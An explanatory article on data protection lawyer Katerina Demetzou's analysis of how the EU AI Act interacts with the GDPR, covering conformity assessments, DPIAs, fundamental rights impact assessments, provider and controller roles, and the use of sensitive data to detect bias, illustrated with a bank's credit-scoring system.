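# Katerina Demetzou on how the EU AI Act interacts with the GDPR

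## Katerina Demetzou and the two laws she compared

Katerina Demetzou is a data protection lawyer who has written about how two European Union laws interact. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for artificial intelligence systems according to the risk they pose. Many systems fall under both laws, so whoever builds or uses them must meet two sets of duties that EU legislators wrote eight years apart and for different purposes. Demetzou worked on the overlap at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank with offices in Washington and Brussels, mostly while the AI Act was still a draft. She has written four texts on it, at least three of them with co-authors.

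### Career and writings

Demetzou studied the concept of "high risk" in the GDPR before she turned to the AI Act. Article 35 GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to put people's rights at "high risk", but the regulation does not define the term. Her 2019 article in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*, *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, has "the unclarified concept of 'high risk'" in its subtitle. She had worked on the problem since 2016 as a doctoral candidate at Radboud University in Nijmegen, under the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's staff page *Katerina Demetzou*. Radboud set the defence of her thesis, *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, for 2 March 2026. The thesis's subtitle, "The Risk of Violation of the Right to Data Protection", suggests she concluded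 that organisations should assess the risk of violating the right itself, and not only the damage that may follow. The AI Act uses "high risk" differently, because its legislators listed the high-risk uses themselves.

Before her doctorate, she earned a law degree in Athens (2012) and a master's in law and technology at Tilburg (2015). She also did traineeships at the Greek data protection authority and at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and advises on draft laws. In November 2022 she was FPF's Policy Counsel for Global Privacy. She was later Senior Counsel, and her last listed role there was affiliated researcher. She worked on data protection law worldwide, and her posts include one on Tanzania's statute.

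Four texts make up her record on the AI Act and its relation to the GDPR:

- FPF's *Introduction to the Conformity Assessment under the draft EU AI Act*, a post from the second half of 2022, compares the AI Act's main pre-market check with the GDPR's impact assessment.
- "The Thin Red Line" (2023), an article in *Computer Law & Security Review* with her FPF colleagues Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna and Sebastião Barros Vale, argues that the GDPR already protects people from harmful automated decisions.
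- Demetzou and Rovilos's *Conformity Assessments Under the proposed EU AI Act* (November 2023) is a step-by-step guide for companies, which FPF published with the compliance software firm OneTrust.
- Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou's *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (April 2025) updates that guide to the final text of the law.

Demetzou probably wrote the 2022 post. FPF's page credits Lee Matheson and Zanfir-Fortuna as "Editors and Contributors" and names no author. The best evidence for Demetzou is the 2023 guide, which repeats several of the post's sentences almost word for word, including the warning that a provider who did not design a system must still make sure it has the required features built in. FPF also named her as the contact for questions about the AI Act when it announced the guide. This isn't proof, because colleagues in one organisation do reuse each other's drafts.

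Andreea Serban is the first author of the 2025 update. According to a note on the title page, Demetzou and Vasileios Rovilos worked on the guide "during their time at the Future of Privacy Forum". Both had left by the time it came out, and nothing in the guide shows who wrote which part.

She appears to have produced no other posts, talks or briefings on the AI Act. *FPF Resources on the EU AI Act*, a running list last updated in April 2026, includes the post and both guides. Most of the other entries have no named author, and none has her name. The only event on her speaker page at ITIF, a technology policy think tank, is a November 2022 webinar on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. FPF has listed her as a trainer, but not for a session on the AI Act.

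### What each law is for

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, whatever technology it uses. Processing means doing almost anything (collecting, storing, combining, scoring, deleting) with information about an identifiable person. The organisation needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a contract with them, and must follow principles such as fairness, accuracy and keeping to the purpose for which it collected the data. Individuals have the right to see their data, have errors corrected, demand erasure and object to processing. Article 22 also restricts important decisions made without human involvement. National data protection authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

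The AI Act regulates AI systems based on their intended use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems. It sets transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and adds no obligations for most other software, such as spam filters. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, such as a lift or a medical device, or the safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

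For the high-risk group, the legislators borrowed the method of product safety law. The maker of a machine sold in the EU must check it against legal requirements before sale, declare that it conforms and attach the CE mark, and the maker of a high-risk AI system must do much the same. The treaty basis fits this model. FPF's 2022 post notes that the proposal rested mainly on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which concerns the internal market, and used the article about personal data only for a few specific rules. The GDPR rests on the article about personal data. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison of the two laws for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says they have "different regulatory logics", because the AI Act combines product safety with a concern for individual rights while the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right.

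Someone whom a bank wrongly rates as a bad risk can use the GDPR to demand her data and have the bank correct it. The AI Act gives her only a few rights. It works mainly by imposing duties that companies must meet before the system is used on her.

The two laws overlap only in part. A system that manages the water supply may be high-risk under the AI Act even if it processes no personal data, and a bank's customer database falls under the GDPR even if it contains no AI. Where the laws overlap, both apply. Serban and colleagues cite Recital 9 of the AI Act, under which the Act complements existing EU law, including data protection law, and leaves it intact. A CE mark therefore does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data.

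### Who has which duties: a bank and its vendor

For example, a software vendor might build a credit-scoring system by training a model on records of past loans. A bank then enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history, receives a score, and grants or refuses the loan. The system is high-risk under the AI Act because Annex III includes the evaluation of people's creditworthiness.

Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in a professional capacity. (In the 2021 and 2022 drafts and the FPF post, the term is "user" instead of "deployer".) The bank takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on the system or modifies it substantially. A bank that builds a scoring system in-house and puts it to use is both provider and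 deployer.

Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bank chooses to score its applicants, so it is the controller. If the vendor runs the system on its own servers and sends the scores back, it is the bank's processor. If the vendor delivers software that the bank runs alone, the vendor may never handle an applicant's data, in which case it has no role under the GDPR towards that applicant.

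Training the model is a separate operation, so the vendor's role in it must be determined separately. A vendor that selects old loan records and trains its product on them decides the purpose and means itself. If those records relate to identifiable borrowers, the vendor is a controller for the training, whatever role it has later.

According to the takeaways of the FPF post, controllers are more likely to be users of AI systems, and providers are more likely to be processors. This view comes from a joint opinion of the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. It is a fair rule of thumb for the scoring stage, but it fits the training stage badly, and several of the provider's duties under the AI Act concern training. The possibility that one actor is both provider and controller is presented in the post as the less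 usual case.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Such a law needs the approval of both the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, and the elected European Parliament. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Their negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and both institutions adopted the Act in the first half of 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its duties to follow in stages. The bans and a duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with applied first, in February 2025.

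Demetzou was therefore writing about a law that was still changing. The 2022 post deals with the Commission's draft, when the Czech presidency of the Council was proposing to shorten the list of high-risk systems. Demetzou and Rovilos had to compare the Council's and the Parliament's versions in detail, including whether a conformity assessment means "verifying" or "demonstrating" that a system meets the requirements. The final Act uses "demonstrating". "The Thin Red Line" also predates the final text. Only the 2025 guide, published after she had left, is based on the law as adopted.

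The start date for the high-risk duties has also kept changing. The 2023 guide gave late 2025 as the expected date for the Act to apply. Its successor gave 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk rules, which was correct in April 2025 but is now out of date.

### The position in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two packages of amendments with similar names. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is now law, changes the AI Act. The wider Digital Omnibus, which is not law, would change the GDPR and the rules on cookies and reporting cyber incidents.

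The Parliament endorsed the AI package on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the law firm Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect three days later. The package mainly delays existing rules. Those for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2028. The package also widens the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, which bears on one of Demetzou's subjects.

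Credit scoring is in the group with the 2027 date. In December 2026 the vendor can still sell its system without a conformity assessment, and the bank can use it without meeting the Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems. The GDPR already applies in full to both of them for every applicant the bank scores.

The wider Digital Omnibus has moved more slowly. The Commission's proposal would amend the GDPR's articles on impact assessments, sensitive data and automated decisions, the three areas Demetzou wrote about. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers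 with codes. Two weeks before the Council agreed its position, the camps in the Parliament were still far from agreement, as Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* for the German news site netzpolitik.org. On 3 December the proposal was still going through the legislative process, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. She also reports that on 24 November the Parliament passed a separate package that would exempt some mid-sized companies from part of the GDPR's record-keeping. That package awaits the Council's approval.

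Companies have also been waiting for guidelines on how the two laws fit together, which the Commission and the EDPB are writing jointly. The EDPB had called for clarification in December 2024, according to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*. In November 2025 Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, expected the guidelines in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026 an EU official promised a draft for public consultation "in the coming months", without waiting for the amendments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). The guidelines could let companies combine the DPIA and the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the AI Act requires of some deployers, in one document, according to a preview in the IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The Commission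 and the EDPB appear not to have published the draft by early December 2026.

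## Three assessments of the same AI system

A bank that buys a credit-scoring system will eventually need three assessments of it. The vendor carries out the conformity assessment under the AI Act, while the bank carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the AI Act. The 2022 Future of Privacy Forum post, which Demetzou probably wrote, compares the conformity assessment with the DPIA. The FRIA was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and Demetzou appears never to have compared it with the DPIA.

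### Weighing risks and checking requirements

Under the GDPR, the controller must first work out whether it needs a DPIA. It can consult the GDPR's own examples, EDPB guidance, and national authorities' lists of processing that always requires one. Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, a provider whose system was on the list of high-risk uses automatically needed a conformity assessment, whether or not the system processed personal data.

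A bank that scores loan applicants can quickly tell whether it needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, repeats the GDPR's example of processing that requires one: a systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects. EU guidelines from 2017 add "evaluation or scoring" as a sign of high risk. According to SCL's *GDPR*, an article for a British society of technology lawyers, the guidelines give the example of a bank that screens its customers against a credit database.

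A DPIA examines a processing operation, including what data the bank uses, in what context and for what purpose, and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. A conformity assessment examines whether the provider built the system itself to the Act's requirements. A scoring model can therefore pass its conformity assessment even if the bank feeds it far more data about applicants than necessary.

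The post's main contrast is in what the assessor does. In a DPIA, the controller identifies risks to people's rights, estimates their severity and likelihood, and chooses measures to reduce them. In a conformity assessment, the provider checks that it has put in place measures that the legislators chose in advance. For example, the bank might find that the system often misjudges self-employed applicants and decide to send their applications to a loan officer. The vendor, however, cannot choose whether its system keeps logs, because the Act requires them.

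This contrast is useful but overstated. The post lists six requirements for high-risk systems but omits the risk management system in Article 9, which was already in the 2021 draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, a companion post from November 2022, mentions this requirement, under which providers would have to identify and analyse the "known and foreseeable risks" of their systems. A provider that does this is weighing risks, much as a controller does in a DPIA. The narrower difference that remains is that the vendor analyses the risks of a product whose purpose it has already fixed, while the bank must also ask whether it should process these data for this purpose at all.

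The 2022 comparison also shows that the vendor's checks on data quality and cybersecurity can inform the bank's DPIA. The EDPS and the EDPB wanted a closer link. In their 2021 joint opinion on the draft, they recommended that the provider make an initial risk assessment that considers the system's technical characteristics. They also suggested making GDPR compliance a precondition for the CE mark, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's companion post.

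### A fixed list or a case-by-case test

Before the AI Act existed, Demetzou (2019), in *GDPR and the Concept of Risk*, used the GDPR's own text to work out what risk means, examining the role and scope that the legislators gave the concept. She added that technologies such as AI affect how lawyers should understand risk, because these technologies are complex, behave with some autonomy, and process and generate vast amounts of personal data. In the subtitle of another 2019 article, she called the DPIA "a tool for accountability". The 2022 post uses the phrase "a major tool for accountability", which is slight further evidence that she wrote it, though the phrase is common among data protection lawyers.

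The post describes the AI Act's fixed list without judging whether it improves on the GDPR's open test. Others debated this at a closed roundtable that FPF and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held in Brussels on 9 November 2022. Michelakaki reports in *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay* that a few speakers wanted general principles and risk assessments instead of a closed list. They thought this would make providers more accountable and let regulators check compliance more flexibly, and they wanted "risk" to mean what it means in the GDPR. Other experts preferred the list because it avoids subjective criteria. They argued that if providers assessed their own risk level, large companies with good lawyers could risk being less cautious. Michelakaki does not name the speakers on either side or mention Demetzou.

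A case in the companion post supports the critics of the list. The Hungarian data protection authority had recently ruled under the GDPR against a bank that used AI to detect the emotions of customers who contacted its help centre. The 2021 draft of the AI Act did not list commercial emotion recognition as high-risk, but the legislators later added emotion recognition to Annex III. Some defenders of the list at the roundtable had asked for a way to update it easily, and one expert objected to leaving this to the Commission, citing its political motives. Under the final Act, the Commission updates the list within set criteria.

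The final Act also lets providers argue that a listed system is not high-risk. Serban and colleagues explain that this exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of something a person has already done. The provider must document its reasoning before sale and register the system. The credit-scoring vendor can't use this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

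The two laws' categories still do not match. Social media recommender systems and AI used in online behavioural advertising may need a DPIA although Annex III does not include them. In *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues compare the GDPR's triggers for a DPIA with Annex III to find the overlaps.

### The guides of 2023 and 2025

The 2023 guide gives a fuller account of the conformity assessment than the post. Demetzou and Rovilos treat it as a framework that combines assessments, requirements for the system's design, and documents. They take a company through four steps:

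1. Find out whether the duty applies. The company asks whether its product is an AI system, whether it is high-risk, and whether the company is the provider.
2. Get the timing right. The assessment comes before the system goes on the market or into use, and the provider must repeat it after a substantial modification. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the changes in advance.
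3. Find out who carries it out. For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider does it alone. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body.
4. Check the system against all seven requirements.

Those requirements show what the authors mean by a framework. Risk management, which the post omitted, is itself an assessment and continues as long as the system is in use. Data governance means checking that the training, validation and testing data are relevant, representative and as free of bias as possible. The provider must design the system so that it keeps logs automatically, can be overseen by a person, and is accurate, robust and secure. The remaining two requirements are technical documentation for the authorities and clear information for the deployer.

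The vendor of a credit-scoring system assesses it internally before sale, with no outside check. The vendor confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the technical documentation shows the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it keeps for ten years, and attaches the CE mark.

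If the system processes personal data, the declaration must state that the system complies with the GDPR. Demetzou and Rovilos infer that a DPIA, where the GDPR requires one, is likely to be part of the declaration. This works for a vendor that is a controller and has done its own DPIA. It is harder to apply to the bank's processing, because the vendor signs before the bank has decided which applicants to score or what data to enter. The vendor can truthfully declare that the design allows lawful use, but not that the bank will use the system lawfully.

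In the 2025 update, Serban and colleagues kept the four steps and seven requirements and added the exemptions for listed systems. They also set out the final rules on when another company becomes the provider. A deployer does so if, for example, it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A bank that started using a general-purpose AI tool it had bought to score applicants would have to do the conformity assessment itself. The original vendor would have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

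Both guides say they do not compare the conformity assessment with assessments under other laws, apart from a short passage on the DPIA. The 2022 post is therefore the only extended comparison that Demetzou is likely to have written.

### Is the vendor a processor or a controller?

The post argues that providers will more often be processors, and concludes that the AI Act fills a gap by giving processors duties over data that the GDPR places on controllers. As part of the conformity assessment, a provider must check its data sets for bias and accuracy, and check that they suit the place and setting in which customers will use the system. The GDPR does not require this of a processor.

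According to Michelakaki, Sebastião Barros Vale, then an EU policy counsel at FPF, said at the roundtable that users will generally be controllers when they deploy a system, while providers will probably be controllers during development if they build it with personal data. The companion post, which has no byline, makes the same argument and extends it to testing and to monitoring after sale. It relies on EDPB guidance that when a law obliges someone to process data, they are normally the controller. If the AI Act obliges a vendor to test its data for bias, the vendor is the controller for that test.

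This undermines the post's claim about a gap, because the data checks concern training, validation and testing, and the vendor is usually a controller at those stages. The GDPR already requires controllers to treat people fairly and keep personal data accurate, and the vendor may need to do its own DPIA.

The claim still fits reasonably well in one arrangement, where the bank hands over its own loan records and instructs the vendor to train a model for the bank alone. The vendor is then plausibly a processor, and the AI Act gives it data-checking duties it would not otherwise have. By Barros Vale's reasoning, though, it could still be a controller for the bias tests.

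A better version of the claim does not depend on the vendor's role. The GDPR's accuracy principle mainly concerns whether the information on each person is correct. A set of correct loan records may still contain hardly any recent immigrants, and a model trained on it may score them badly. The AI Act requires the vendor to look for this kind of problem in the data set as a whole, so it adds to the GDPR even when the vendor is a controller.

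At the scoring stage, a vendor that hosts the system is normally the bank's processor. But as the provider, the vendor must also define the system's intended purpose, and the companion post leaves open whether this makes it a joint controller with the bank, even if it never sees an applicant's data. In *Jehovan todistajat*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a religious community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if the community had no access to them.

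Both guides give the example of a provider that is also a controller and must do a DPIA as well as a conformity assessment. Neither repeats the view that providers are usually processors.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

One speaker at the roundtable had suggested that a broader fundamental rights assessment could complement the DPIA. The Parliament put such a duty in its 2023 position, and a narrower version became Article 27 of the final Act. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It therefore covers the bank. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) says the FRIA is mandatory for "most deployers" of high-risk systems, but this is too broad. An ordinary private company that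 uses AI to screen job applicants does not need one, although recruitment is a high-risk use.

Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how human oversight will work
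- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when these facts change. Some descriptions of the FRIA include duties from the Parliament's draft that negotiators left out of Article 27. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), for example, includes environmental considerations and a six-week period for equality bodies and data protection authorities to comment.

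Under Article 27(4) of the AI Act, if a DPIA done under the GDPR already meets some of the FRIA's requirements, the FRIA "shall complement" that DPIA. The bank can reuse its DPIA, but the DPIA alone does not fulfil the duty to carry out a FRIA. How much the bank can reuse depends on how broadly it wrote the DPIA. In its contribution, the ADAPT Centre contrasts the FRIA, as a review of all fundamental rights, with assessments of a single issue such as data protection. This understates the DPIA's scope, because Article 35 GDPR refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, which include discrimination by a scoring model. In practice, though, a company may well focus its DPIA on privacy and security, and would then have more to add in the FRIA.

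Scholars also disagree about what a FRIA should measure. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* argues that Article 27 provides for only an indirect assessment of rights, and that a suitable approach to legal risk would make a direct one possible. The subtitle of Demetzou's thesis suggests a similar issue in the GDPR.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, interprets Article 27 and proposes a method for carrying out the assessment it requires. He thinks standard-setters could also use the method for the fundamental rights part of the conformity assessment. The vendor and the bank could then analyse rights in the same terms, which would make it easier for the bank to reuse the vendor's findings. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) addresses the more practical problem of transferring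 information from the DPIA to the FRIA. The Commission and the EDPB may settle some of this in the joint guidelines they are still writing.

### The bank example

| | Conformity assessment | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Vendor | Bank | Bank |
| When | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Before processing applicants' data | Before first using the system |
| Duty applies from | 2 December 2027 | Already applies | 2 December 2027 |
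| Main question | Does the system meet the seven requirements? | Is the processing necessary and proportionate, and how can the bank reduce the risks? | Whom could this use harm, and what will the bank do about it? |
| Where the result goes | Vendor keeps the file for the authorities | Bank keeps it, and consults the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor for a bank |

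The table leaves out the vendor's own DPIA, which the vendor probably needs before it trains the model on borrowers' records. The vendor then completes the conformity assessment and gives the bank instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and human oversight measures.

Suppose the bank learns from the instructions that scores are less reliable for people with a short credit history. The AI Act requires the bank to use such information in its DPIA. The vendor doesn't know how many of the bank's applicants have short histories or what happens to those who get a low score, so the bank has to add this. It might decide to have a loan officer review every refusal of an applicant with a short history. In the FRIA, the bank can reuse that analysis and add what is missing, such as how often it will run the system, whether the problem mainly affects young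 people or recent immigrants, and how a rejected applicant can complain.

The bank must also monitor the system and report malfunctions to the vendor, which uses these reports to update its risk analysis. If the vendor then retrains the model in a way it had not planned for, and this affects compliance with the requirements, the vendor must repeat the conformity assessment. The bank would have to revisit its DPIA and FRIA, because the error rates it relied on may no longer be right.

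In December 2026 only the DPIA is compulsory, so the bank has to do it before the vendor has any duty under the AI Act to supply this information. If the vendor hosts the system as a processor, the GDPR requires it to help the bank with the DPIA. If the bank runs the software itself, it has to negotiate for the information in the purchase contract. In the companion post, the Future of Privacy Forum had proposed a general duty on providers to help customers comply with the GDPR, even when the providers are not processors. The legislators did not adopt it, but the compulsory instructions for use will give customers much of the same help from December 2027.

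## Training data and sensitive data for detecting bias

Suppose the vendor of the credit-scoring system wants to know whether its scores disadvantage an ethnic minority. They can do so even though the vendor never gave the model data on ethnicity, because a postcode can stand in for it. To check, the vendor needs to know the ethnicity of at least some of the people it scores, but Article 9 GDPR generally forbids it to process this information.

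*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) explains such a test with an example based on a real Dutch audit. A government agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and it uses an AI system to find students who give a false address. The system relies on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. To check for ethnic bias, the agency can calculate how strongly each factor correlates with ethnicity. It can then try to predict ethnicity from all three, because factors that seem unrelated to ethnicity individually can reveal it in combination. If the prediction is accurate, the factors are a proxy for ethnicity, but the agency must still judge whether the system discriminates.

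EU directives ban discrimination on six grounds, and the GDPR treats data on four of them (disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation) as special category data. The vendor can test for bias against women or older applicants under the GDPR's ordinary rules. For the other four grounds, it could ask people for explicit consent, but van Bekkum thinks organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. He also knew of no national law in Europe that allowed organisations to process special category data to test for bias.

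### The 2022 post's answer

The Future of Privacy Forum post, which Demetzou probably wrote, finds a way through in three steps:

1. The draft AI Act required providers to examine the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems for bias.
2. It let them process special category data for this purpose, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation. This permission was in Article 10(5), which the post quotes without citing the paragraph.
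3. Article 9(2)(g) GDPR lifts the ban on processing that is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. The AI Act would be that EU law.

Barros Vale was more cautious. He wrote that Article 10(5) "could also potentially facilitate" compliance with Article 9(2)(g), provided that countering bias counts as a substantial public interest and the Act contains suitable safeguards. The argument on lawful grounds in the Future of Privacy Forum's companion post is best credited to him, because he presented the post's analysis at the November 2022 roundtable.

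The legislators confirmed the 2022 post's reading. Under Recital 70 of the final Act, providers may process special category data to detect and correct bias "as a matter of substantial public interest", and the recital cites Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. The permission could still be challenged before the Court of Justice, because Article 9(2)(g) also requires the law to be proportionate to its aim and to respect the essence of the right to data protection.

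### The conditions in the final Act

The draft permission was a single sentence. In the final Article 10(5), the provider may use special category data only exceptionally and as far as "strictly necessary", and must meet six conditions:

- It cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
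- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality see the data.
- It does not let other parties receive or access the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The conditions address the main objection to the permission, which is that collecting sensitive data creates its own risks. A vendor that records the ethnicity of thousands of borrowers for a bias test holds sensitive data it didn't have before. It could leak that data, or someone inside the company could use it for another purpose.

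The first condition may be the hardest to apply. Van Bekkum reads "strictly necessary" in light of the Court of Justice's case law, under which an organisation must choose the least intrusive suitable measure. The vendor would therefore have to consider weaker tests first. The auditors in the Dutch case had no sensitive data, so they tested for bias against groups outside the protected categories. Such a test can give a first impression of bias but can't show whether a system disadvantages a particular ethnic group.

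### The vendor still needs a legal basis

Even if an exemption lifts the ban in Article 9, the vendor also needs a legal basis under Article 6 GDPR, such as a legal obligation or a legitimate interest, as it would for any processing of personal data. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about an employee's health data, that an organisation relying on an exemption in Article 9 must also have a basis under Article 6. The AI Act's conditions for bias data apply in addition to the GDPR. The 2022 post doesn't discuss which Article 6 basis the vendor would use.

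A vendor that tests its system in December 2026 would more plausibly rely on legitimate interest than on legal obligation as its legal basis, because the Act's duty to examine data for bias applies only from 2 December 2027. The vendor would have to show that the test is necessary for a legitimate aim, and that the interests of the people whose data it uses do not outweigh that aim.

The Act itself rarely provides a legal ground for processing personal data, and under Recital 63 it should not be read as providing one unless it specifically says so. The vendor therefore can't use the Act's requirement for representative data to justify collecting whatever would make its data representative. Article 2(7), as amended in 2026, mentions two provisions that qualify the general rule that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. One is the permission for bias data, and the other concerns regulatory sandboxes,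 which are supervised environments for testing new systems. Recital 140 explains that developers in a sandbox may, under specified conditions, re-use personal data collected for other purposes to build certain public-interest systems.

### Who may test, and who has the data

Michelakaki reports that speakers at the 2022 roundtable said companies selling to other businesses do not usually process sensitive data and would have to ask third parties for access. The credit-scoring vendor, for example, has no contact with loan applicants, and the bank that deals with them may never have recorded their ethnicity.

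The final Act of 2024 made this harder in two ways. It gave the permission only to providers, so the bank, as a deployer, couldn't use it to collect ethnicity data. It also required the vendor, as the provider, to keep the data from "other parties". That wording clearly stops the vendor from passing the data on, but it is less clear whether the vendor may receive the data from a bank.

Van Bekkum notes two more limits on the permission. It covered only high-risk systems, which excluded a Dutch dating app even though the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had told its developer to remove bias from the algorithm. It also covered only the data sets used for development. On his reading, a provider could not collect sensitive data to look for biases in the model itself or biases that arise when a customer uses it in a new context, which is a serious limit for a vendor concerned mainly with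 the scores.

The European Parliament and the Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package that also delayed the high-risk rules, removed some of these limits. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, with the same six conditions. The permission now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the recitals, it was extended because a deployer's own actions can cause bias, as can systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The new permission starts to apply before the duty to examine data for bias, so that providers can prepare.

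The Commission had proposed to relax the standard for using sensitive data to detect bias from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS supported the wider permission in principle, but asked for clear limits on its use outside high-risk systems to prevent abuse. According to the National Law Review, they also wanted to keep strict necessity, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored it. Their request for clear limits had less success. Outside high-risk systems, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, which excludes trivial biases but still leaves each company to judge whether its case qualifies.

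The bank can now run the test itself. It could ask a sample of applicants for their ethnicity, compare the scores and error rates of different groups, and send the vendor only the aggregate results. This would avoid giving other parties access to individual applicants' data, though the sample may be skewed if many applicants refuse to answer. The bank would also need an Article 6 basis other than legal obligation, because Article 4a permits but does not require deployers to test for bias.

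The bank's permission may even be wider than the vendor's. Article 4a still links the permission to the examination of data sets under Article 10 for providers of high-risk systems, but not for deployers. If van Bekkum's narrow reading is right, the bank may use ethnicity data to check the scores, while the vendor may use such data only to check its data sets. The legislators probably didn't intend this.

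The change also shows a weakness in the 2022 post's reasoning, which derived the exemption from the duty to examine data for bias. Since 2026, companies without that duty can use the exemption, so the permission matters for Article 9(2)(g) rather than the duty.

### Ordinary training data

Most of the vendor's training data is less sensitive, covering income, debts and whether people repaid. Article 9 does not usually apply to these data, but Article 6 does. The 2022 post describes the Act's data-quality rules as intertwined with the GDPR principles of lawfulness, fairness, purpose limitation and accuracy. It doesn't set out a theory of when a provider may use personal data for training.

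The AI Act and the GDPR connect most clearly on purpose limitation. Under the final Article 10, a provider's data governance must cover the origin of its data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. If a bank records repayments to manage its loans and a vendor then trains a product on that data, the purpose has changed. The vendor's records would show this change, and the GDPR determines whether it is lawful.

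Lawfulness fits less well, because Article 10 concerns the quality of the data and does not give the vendor a legal ground for using them. The post also leaves out data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs. That principle is the most likely to conflict with the Act, which requires data to be representative and as complete as possible. The conflict may be manageable. Participants at a 2025 symposium discussed guidance in which the French data protection authority confirms that minimisation can work for AI training, according to a report by the Future of Privacy Forum and Brussels Privacy Hub.

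Barros Vale examined lawfulness in more detail. He argued that the draft required providers to train and test high-risk systems on good data but did not explain when they could collect personal data from public sources to do so. Each of the usual GDPR justifications seemed narrow to him, at least for sensitive data. Consent is often unfeasible, and legitimate interest plays a limited role when the data are sensitive. The GDPR also exempts sensitive data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves, but the EDPB and an adviser to the Court of Justice interpreted this exemption strictly, and the Court interpreted it similarly in 2023.

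Barros Vale's main evidence was the enforcement against Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photos of faces from the internet to build a search engine for identifying people. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. He concluded that these cases could make it much harder for AI providers to gather data from the web to test their models for bias.

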